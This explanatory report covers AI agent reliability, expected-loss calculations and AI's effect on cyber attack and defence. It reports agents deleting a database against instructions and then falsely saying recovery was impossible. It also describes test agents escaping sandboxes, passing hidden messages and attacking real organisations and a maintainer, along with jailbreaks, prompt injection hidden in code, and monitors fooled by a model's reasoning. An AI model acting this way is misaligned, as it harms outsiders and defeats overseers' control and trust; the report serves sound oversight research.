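An agent with an error rate of 1% completes 100 steps without an error 36.6% of the time. With an error rate of 0.1%, it completes 1,000 steps without an error 36.8% of the time. The results are nearly equal because the expected number of errors, *e* × *n* (the error rate times the number of steps), is one in both cases, and when errors are rare, the chance of finishing without one depends almost entirely on that number. The better agent would complete the original 100 steps without an error 90% of the time, but giving it a task ten times as long cancels that gain.

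Anyone who always gives an agent tasks at its 50% time horizon should expect half of them to fail, whether the horizon is an hour or a week.

The formula underestimates agents that notice and correct their own errors. It also gives every error the same weight, although most waste minutes and only a few have serious consequences.

### Expected loss and the break-even point

To include the cost, multiply three numbers:

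expected loss = number of actions × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose Dana is choosing between two assistants. She would let the weaker one do only small jobs, such as sending invitations. The stronger one makes a tenth as many mistakes per action, so she would also let it place orders and make payments.

| | Weaker assistant | Stronger assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in a year | 100 | 2,000 |
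| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average harm per failure | $100 | $1,000 |
| Expected failures | 1 | 2 |
| Expected loss | $100 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss per action | $1 | $1 |

The stronger assistant is ten times as reliable, yet Dana's expected loss is twenty times as large. For the loss not to grow, the failure rate has to fall by at least as much as the other two numbers rise together:

old failure rate ÷ new failure rate ≥ growth in actions × growth in harm per failure

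Here the right-hand side is 20 × 10, or 200. To break even, the stronger assistant would have to fail once in 20,000 actions instead of once in 1,000.

The stronger assistant can still be the right choice despite its larger total loss. Both assistants lose the same amount per action, and the stronger one loses more only because it takes twenty times as many actions. If each action saves Dana $5, her net gain rises from $400 to $8,000. But this reasoning works only for losses that Dana bears herself, because a customer whose payment goes astray gets no share of her savings.

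The calculation also relies on an average, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 failures cost nothing and the remaining one costs $1 million. The average is still $1,000, but over a year's 2,000 actions Dana has only about a 0.2% chance of having the expensive failure. Her records would almost certainly show no loss until the year a failure closed the firm. When thousands of firms use the same model, their failures may also happen at the same time, which leaves the average unchanged but makes the largest combined loss in a single day much larger.

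The three numbers also aren't independent. People often increase the other two because the failure rate has fallen, as in Anthropic's comparison with the mountain guide. Whether they increase them by more than the break-even amount is an empirical question.

### A deleted database

One well-known accident involved neither an attacker nor an unusually powerful model. Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, but he recovered it.

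Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and said the company would automatically keep customers' test databases separate from their live ones. An agent that made the same mistake during development would then destroy only a test copy. The failure rate would stay the same, but each failure would do less harm. Lemkin's instruction had been a weaker protection because it worked only if the model followed it.

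The false report about the backup could have done as much harm as the deletion, since a more trusting user might have given up on recovering the data. But a single accident can't show how risky the agent was overall. That would require knowing how many other customers gave it similar access and had no trouble.

### Rarer and worse at Anthropic

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during its own use of Claude Mythos Preview. In one, an early version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In several other cases, early versions obtained login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. Anthropic detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and found early versions hiding a violation in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Those rates are low, but a busy company can quickly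 generate a million outputs, which would include 100 attempts at a rate of one in 10,000.

Unwanted actions also became less common than with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic put the models in a simulated workplace with a difficult task, little time and nobody to ask for guidance. The final version of Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases and gave up without looking properly for a safe solution in another 0.5%. Failure First puts the combined rate at 0.8%, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6. If harmful failures fell by the same factor of ten, Mythos Preview would do less total damage than Opus 4.6 as long as use multiplied by average harm per failure grew less than tenfold. The system card gives no figure for the growth in use or in harm per failure.

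It reports, however, that failures became rarer but more severe. Even the early versions that caused the most severe incidents were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Without knowing how much harm the incidents caused, nobody can say whether the greater severity outweighed the lower frequency.

Mythos Preview's behavior during training foreshadowed the events of the following summer. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get past network restrictions to download data that would give it a shortcut, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes.

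### Tests that reached real people and companies

In July 2026, three organisations discovered that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and companies. These tests usually require an agent to break into a mock computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking so they can measure everything the model can do. One of the three organisations was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

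| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | An unreleased research model | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and two others | Mythos 5 |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got past the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Known extent | About 17,600 actions at Hugging Face | 7 runs in four incidents | 10 of 122 runs |
| Discovery | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | A review of old records | A security alert during the tests |

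Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents went there to look for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but they had found a way to leave messages and so could build on one another's discoveries.

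Over several days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions and found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, but found no unauthorised software changes that had shipped. The agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

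None of this improved the agents' scores. Most already had the text they needed, but they had read a public description of the test and concluded that it would also check their method, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Some agents refused to take part, and others argued over which actions were acceptable.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. A team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It then locked away the research model, delayed training runs and tightened its isolation of test machines. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show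 within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

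Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

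Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This probably understates the danger from an exposed agent, because the review covered every run that *could* have reached the internet. The count was also incomplete, as Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, from January 2026, in records the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other kinds of test, and found no more cases as serious.

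At AISI, seven models made 122 attempts at one challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people or organisations, across 10 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

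### Do newer models fail less often?

All three organisations' figures come from particular models in particular tests, so comparisons of several models in the same situation are better evidence on the failure rate. These comparisons disagree on whether more capable models fail more or less often.

| Simulated test | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's workplace test: destructive or ineffective | Opus 4.6: 8.2% | Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
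| Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident: severely harmful action | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| AISI's test for attacks on outside software projects: most severe stage | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6% | GPT-6 Astra: 29% |

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report the AISI figures in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a hacking test had gone badly and the internet appeared to be open by accident, and used another model to simulate everything the agent interacted with. Their 29% may be too low, because some runs ended while the agent was still working towards an attack, or too high as an estimate of real behaviour, because Astra sometimes recognised that its surroundings were fake. The 0% for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller set of scenarios.

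Astra often asked for permission, which the older OpenAI models never did, but asking makes an agent safer only if somebody is there to answer. In the ten scenarios that provoked it most, Astra asked at least once in 82% of runs. Each time it received the same automatic message to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that message as approval.

The Anthropic results have a similar weakness. In Anthropic's re-creation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real life. Still, GPT-6 Astra did much worse than GPT-5.5 in the same simulations, which suggests that competence does not reliably make failures rarer. GPT-6 Astra is also the more capable attacker, so both the failure rate and the harm per failure would have increased.

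### Bad containment or dangerous competence?

One explanation for the incidents is that the testers contained their agents badly. AISI gave agents with hacking skills an open internet connection, turned off the safety filters and, in some runs, accidentally gave the agents reason to think the task had no permitted solution. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. Anthropic still says its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended.

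Small changes around the model can greatly alter its behavior, which also supports this reading. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions could reduce the tendency more than a hundredfold. Souly's group took the ten scenarios that provoked GPT-6 Astra most and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it.

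Competence may instead have turned ordinary set-up errors into real harm. The OpenAI incident fits this reading best, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and had tested the sandbox. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws, which a weaker model would probably not have managed. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

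AISI's own numbers show that the set-up wasn't the whole explanation. Under similar conditions, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models never did so in 44 runs between them. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, yet the earliest incident it found dates from January 2026. Older models may have been unable to do much with an open connection, or the connection may have been closed in earlier tests.

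Persistence mattered more than hacking skill in what happened at Anthropic, where the models used basic techniques. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, far longer than an agent like Auto-GPT could have stayed on task.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that they had no internet access and seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It withdrew the strong form of that claim in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

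AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run just before the attack, using a summary of the agent's earlier work. They added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and simulated everything that followed. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 additions, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

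Neither a misleading prompt nor competence can fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic's internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 and stopped once it recognised a real target, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the situation. Opus 5.5 never attacked in Järviniemi's experiment, perhaps partly because it was more alert to being tested. Models of similar ability can evidently respond very differently to evidence that they are about to hurt someone, probably because of their training.

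Together, the incidents support a combination of the two readings. Poor containment explains why outsiders were exposed at Anthropic and AISI. A closed connection would have protected them whatever the models were like. Poor containment explains less at OpenAI, where the agents defeated the containment. In all three cases, the testers had told the agents to hack something and had removed the usual safeguards, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how an assistant that books meetings would behave. AISI knows of no clear signs of similar activity outside tests, but *AI Safety* (2026) describes one milder case from everyday use, in which a personal agent on a routine task exploited a software weakness to get what its user wanted.

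### Records that would settle the question

An experiment could separate the two readings by giving older and newer models the same task in two sealed copies of a test environment, one properly isolated and one with a deliberate configuration error. If only the newer models exploited the error, competence would be the main cause, but if older and newer models exploited it equally often, the main cause would be the error. If the newest models also escaped the properly isolated copy, proper isolation would no longer be enough. Models may behave differently when they recognise a simulation, so the results would also need support from records of real use.

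Those records would first need to show how much work the agents do. Anthropic reports incidents as a share of outputs or transcripts, AISI reports them as a share of runs, and Hugging Face counted individual actions, so nobody can combine the figures into one failure rate. For each version of a model, a useful record would give the number of actions it took, the permissions it had, the length of its tasks and whether anyone was supervising.

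Near misses are more common than disasters and can give an earlier warning. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access weeks before the intrusion, and Mythos Preview had tried to get past network restrictions in training. One week before its own incident, AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. But counts of near misses are hard to interpret, because better monitoring finds more of them even when behaviour stays the same. Records should separate attempts that a safeguard blocked from those that failed by luck.

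Monitors would fail to detect some near misses. When Anthropic tried its new monitors of written reasoning on the July incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. An organisation that relied on such monitors might record the fewest incidents for the model that was best at justifying them.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns losses. The first accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI describe which systems the agents reached but don't estimate the cost of the damage. A full estimate would include the victims' investigations and repairs, and the time of people such as the maintainer who had to deal with the fake accounts. It would also list each loss separately, since an average could hide the rare disaster that matters most.

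Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and a process for handling incidents. Another reason to collect data from real use is that confirming a low failure rate takes many observations. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 20,000 actions, a tester needs to see about 60,000 actions without a failure. Dana's assistant would take 30 years to perform that many. A company with millions of users could observe them in a day, but it would still depend on people like Dana to report failures its monitors didn't detect.

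## Do more capable agents help attackers more than defenders?

The agents in the July incidents attacked outsiders although nobody had asked them to. Criminals and spies do ask for attacks, but how much they gain from a stronger agent depends on more than its skill. A model that can break into a network in a test may refuse a stranger's request to do the same, and even if it agrees, it may add little to what the criminal could already do. A model's ability, its willingness to help attackers, and its practical benefit to attackers and to defenders therefore need separate evidence.

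### From known flaws to hacking competitions

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent tools and the public descriptions of 15 "one-day" software flaws, which are publicly known but which many users haven't fixed. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five tries each. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one (7%). GPT-4 was thus much better at exploiting flaws that others had found than at finding them itself.

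The security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed even that. In his reply, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he notes that most of the flaws were of a few familiar kinds. The Stack reports that he found public exploits for 11 of the 15, all very simple, and that the agent could search the web. It might therefore have copied exploits, and outsiders couldn't check because Fang's group hadn't released the prompts, the agent's code or its outputs. A copied exploit would be just as useful to a criminal, but the agent would have added little, since criminals can search the web themselves.

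In a later experiment, reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) asked agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a flaw that had no public exploit. They solved most of his challenges in less than an hour, and the full budget for one attempt with Opus 4.5 was about $30.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) shows the same progress over a longer period. Its 40 tasks come from four professional hacking competitions and, like the July tests, require finding hidden text. When the test appeared, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken a team almost 25 hours. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had essentially reached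 the test's maximum score. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, since competitors often publish their solutions and later models may have trained on them.

AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, much as METR does for software tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

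### Breaking into a whole network

A real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, the one Anthropic gave its partners, finished in 6 of 10.

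The institute then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. It planted no weak route. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models got into the network in every completed run.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Weak, with a planted route | Many standard protections, no planted route |
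| People defending it | None | None |
| Starting point | Access to the network | More internal access than intended, through a set-up error, but no login credentials |
| First successes | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although more time or different prompting might have helped it. Time and cost also fell quickly. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for its successor. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run.

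Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. This weakens the old objection that models only repeat published exploits.

But the test leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had automated protections but no security team watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection. The range had no cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most company networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. Because of the set-up error, the models started much like an attacker who already had a foothold. Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave some uncertainty about the true success rate, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would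 get the same result about one time in twenty.

AISI nevertheless calls the result a floor, because a model that passes a test might also have passed a harder one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware that were difficult enough to reach the models' limits. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

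AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off. The results show what the models can do for someone who has bypassed the safeguards, or for the developer's own staff, but not what an ordinary ChatGPT user can get from them.

### What a model will agree to do

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures how willing agents are to carry out openly malicious tasks. It contains 110 tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, with several variants of each. The tools are simulated, so the agent can "send" a message or "buy" a forged document without affecting anyone. The test records refusals and also scores how much of the task the agent completes, because a model that agrees but then fails is of little use to a criminal.

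Most models in 2024 were surprisingly willing to attempt harmful tasks. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of them and GPT-4o about half, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%. When the researchers added the same jailbreak text to every task, GPT-4o's refusals fell to 14% and Claude's to 17%. Claude's average score on the harmful tasks rose from 13.5% to 68.7%, so the jailbreak had removed most of Claude's refusals and left it able to do the work. Its high refusal rate on plain requests was a poor guide to how it would respond to a jailbreak.

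Developers have since added safeguards outside the model, including filters that inspect requests and replies, but determined attackers still get around them. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against even the best-defended systems. AISI's researchers are far more skilled than most criminals, so a filter they can defeat may still stop many attackers.

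OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", when it released the model in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened the protections against harmful use. OpenAI tightened the limits again for GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 describes a version with fewer refusals that OpenAI reserves for approved security professionals, whose use it monitors. The company needs this version because defenders testing their own networks make many of the same requests as intruders. Strict refusals obstruct both groups, and criminals have more reason than defenders to look for another model.

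A new model may be far better at hacking than the model it replaced and still give ordinary users less help with it, because it refuses more of their requests.

### What criminals and spies have done

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped to break in, chose which data to take and drafted the demands. Another customer, who had little technical skill, used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200.

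Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. The operators had persuaded Claude that they worked for a security firm doing legitimate tests. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its claims.

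These reports show that attackers used agents for real intrusions in 2025, with models far weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. Estimating the marginal risk would require knowing how many of those intrusions would have failed without AI, which the reports don't establish. Anthropic can also see only its own customers' activity.

In September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, without a comparable rise in attacks. But on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used free software frameworks written for testing a company's defences, and ran them on cheap open models or on models they accessed through illegal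 resellers. One of the frameworks was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

According to the NCSC, the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and had only tools that a typical attacker would have. They were faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so any organisation that is looking can easily detect them, though that could change if someone designs a quieter agent. Good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

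On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure in many countries since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). This suggests that the rise extends well beyond Britain, although the warning describes targets and does not count successful attacks.

Making attacks faster and cheaper can matter as much as making new ones possible. Suppose an attack on a small firm succeeds 2% of the time and brings in $5,000 when it does, so an average attempt earns $100. A criminal whose time is worth $400 a day won't spend a day on it. If an agent can make the same attempt for $20, the attack becomes profitable, even though the agent is no better at it than the criminal. Dana's printing firm may have been safe for years because attacking it would have cost more than it earned.

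Three weeks before the agency's finding, when its chief executive launched its annual review, experts had still seen no rise in the exploitation of software flaws to match the number of new discoveries, according to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true. Agents may have replaced human labour in attacks that would have happened anyway, or they may mostly exploit stolen keys and careless settings, which don't count as software flaws. Investigators may also have become better at recognising an agent's work.

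### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

One of the few studies to compare people with and without AI comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Both groups then attempted practical tasks in a laboratory, related to the skills needed to work with viruses.

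The models made no significant difference. In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group with only the internet. With so few people finishing, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the full set. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate put their success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have modestly reduced success or greatly increased it.

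This trial is better evidence about practical gain than an exam score, because a model that answers every question correctly may still be unable to help someone with poor manual skills. But the participants worked in the summer of 2025, when METR's time horizon for the leading models was about two hours. It has since reached about a working week. That measure covers software tasks rather than laboratory work, and the manual part may be as hard as it was. Still, only a repeat with current models would show whether the result holds for novices, and the trial didn't test how much trained biologists gain.

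### Project Glasswing, Firefox and curl

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that defenders could find and fix flaws in important software before others had anything comparable. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published some of the clearest results. A collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one version of Firefox. *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that Mozilla's first evaluation of Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes in a later version. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) Mozilla judged the model as good as elite human researchers, but the model found no kinds of flaw that they couldn't have found. Mozilla took this as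 good news because it implies that the number of flaws is limited and that defenders might eventually find them all.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed how much of this came from the model. It separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it, and the evidence for the two differs a good deal. On an index built from about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

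Evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

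Results from curl, a widely used data-transfer program, support the sceptics. The AI model Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in code that the maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model searched better than those tools. But curl is a single, unusually well-checked project, so these results can't show how the model would do on neglected code.

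Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage of Mythos Preview is probably in sorting real flaws from false alarms. The model can often prove that a suspected flaw is real by writing a working exploit, so maintainers waste less time on flaws that don't exist. This ability to write exploits helps defenders, but it also makes the model more dangerous to release.

### Finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw

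Defenders protect nobody merely by finding a flaw. Somebody has to confirm it, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing and publish it, and then every user has to install it. An attacker has to find the flaw, write an exploit and reach a machine that still has the old software. If the attacker finds the flaw first, all users are vulnerable until the maker notices. If the defender is first, a different race begins when the fix comes out, because the fix itself tells attackers what was wrong. For each user:

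days exposed = days until the user installs the fix − days until an attacker has a working exploit

A result of zero or less means that the user was in time.

Suppose the maker of Dana's accounting software publishes a fix on a Monday and she installs it ten days later. If attackers need two weeks to write an exploit, she is never exposed. If an agent writes one in a day, the same delay leaves her exposed for nine days. Automatic installation within twelve hours would protect her in both cases. Heelan's agents needed less than an hour for most of his challenges, which suggests that the time attackers need to write an exploit is shrinking fast.

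Finding more flaws can make people who are slow to update less safe. The NCSC's chief executive said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. These fixes protect the people who install them, but everyone else is left with hundreds of weaknesses that attackers can now read about. Hospitals, factories and small firms often have old machines that they can't easily update, and some old products no longer have a maker to fix them.

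Finding flaws is also faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, though most developers had not yet had time to respond. Each fix needs attention from someone who knows the program, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. According to Martin, his argument rests on two differences. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, while much defensive work gives no such signal. Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. An attacker who fails can try again, but a defender's agent works on live systems and may cut off a whole company with one bad rule. A person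 therefore has to approve the agent's actions, which slows the defence to human speed.

Chismon's argument is strongest for responding to an intrusion in progress. It applies much less to Mozilla's work, where the signal was as clear as an attacker's and engineers could test each fix before releasing it. He thinks defenders can begin with low-risk tasks, such as having an agent summarise reports of new threats. He expects the imbalance to last at least for the short term, but not forever.

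The balance also depends on the kind of weakness. Mozilla can fix a browser flaw once for all its users, but each organisation has to find its own forgotten keys and unprotected connections to its software, which are among the NCSC's examples from the autumn. So even if Project Glasswing succeeds completely, firms could still be open to much of what attackers have been doing since September.

### How long does a restricted release help?

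Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, but how much that helps depends on how soon attackers get a similar model. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the more recent gap holds, counting from April 2026, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

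That calculation may be too pessimistic. AISI warned that the figure doesn't predict whether open models will match the sudden jump of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, the institute and its American counterpart found that a new Chinese open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models. Other companies can shorten the head start too. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a wide release less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, though with protections against misuse.

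Open weights affect whether attackers can get a model to help them, as well as how much it can help. Anthropic could close the accounts of the people it caught in 2025, study what they had done and improve its filters, but nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. Its user can also remove its safety training, as Panfilov's group did in their experiments on jailbreaks, and run it where no company sees the requests. But defenders can use open models too. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project has little chance of being selected for Project Glasswing, but could use a free model to search the code for vulnerabilities.

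The four to seven months before open models catch up therefore help some defenders much more than others. In that time, a browser maker with a security team can fix hundreds of flaws and deliver the fixes automatically, but a firm that installs updates once a year gains almost nothing.

### When an attacker turns the defender's agent

Using an agent for defence also gives attackers a new target. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, tested agents on a task that AI companies advertise, checking somebody else's code for security problems. They hid instructions in the code. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that examined it ran the researchers' commands on the user's machine, and the products' existing protections didn't prevent this.

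Prompt injection is a particular problem for security agents that check code a company doesn't trust, because they routinely read material that may be hostile. These agents also tend to have wide access, since they must inspect systems and run programs.

AI Now Institute concludes that organisations shouldn't use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, and doubts that approval by hurried people would help. The demonstration proves that the attack is possible but doesn't show how often it succeeds, and the recommendation goes further than the experiment supports. An agent that examines code on an isolated machine with no passwords could still follow the hidden instructions, but this wouldn't give the attacker much. The agent might, however, report that dangerous code is safe. A company that acted on such reports automatically would still be at risk, and AI Now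 also warns against doing that.

Mozilla, by contrast, was searching its own code, where a stranger has much less opportunity to hide instructions. The danger is greatest for organisations that use agents to check software from suppliers they don't know.

### Measurements that would show who gains

Defenders currently count the flaws they have fixed, while security agencies count the attacks they have noticed. These counts can't be compared directly, and neither shows whether people lose more or less to attacks than before, though some other measurements could.

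| Measurement | A sign that attackers are gaining | A sign that defenders are gaining |
|---|---|---|
| Days from a published fix to the first exploit, and to installation by most users | Exploits arrive before most users have installed the fix | Most users install it first |
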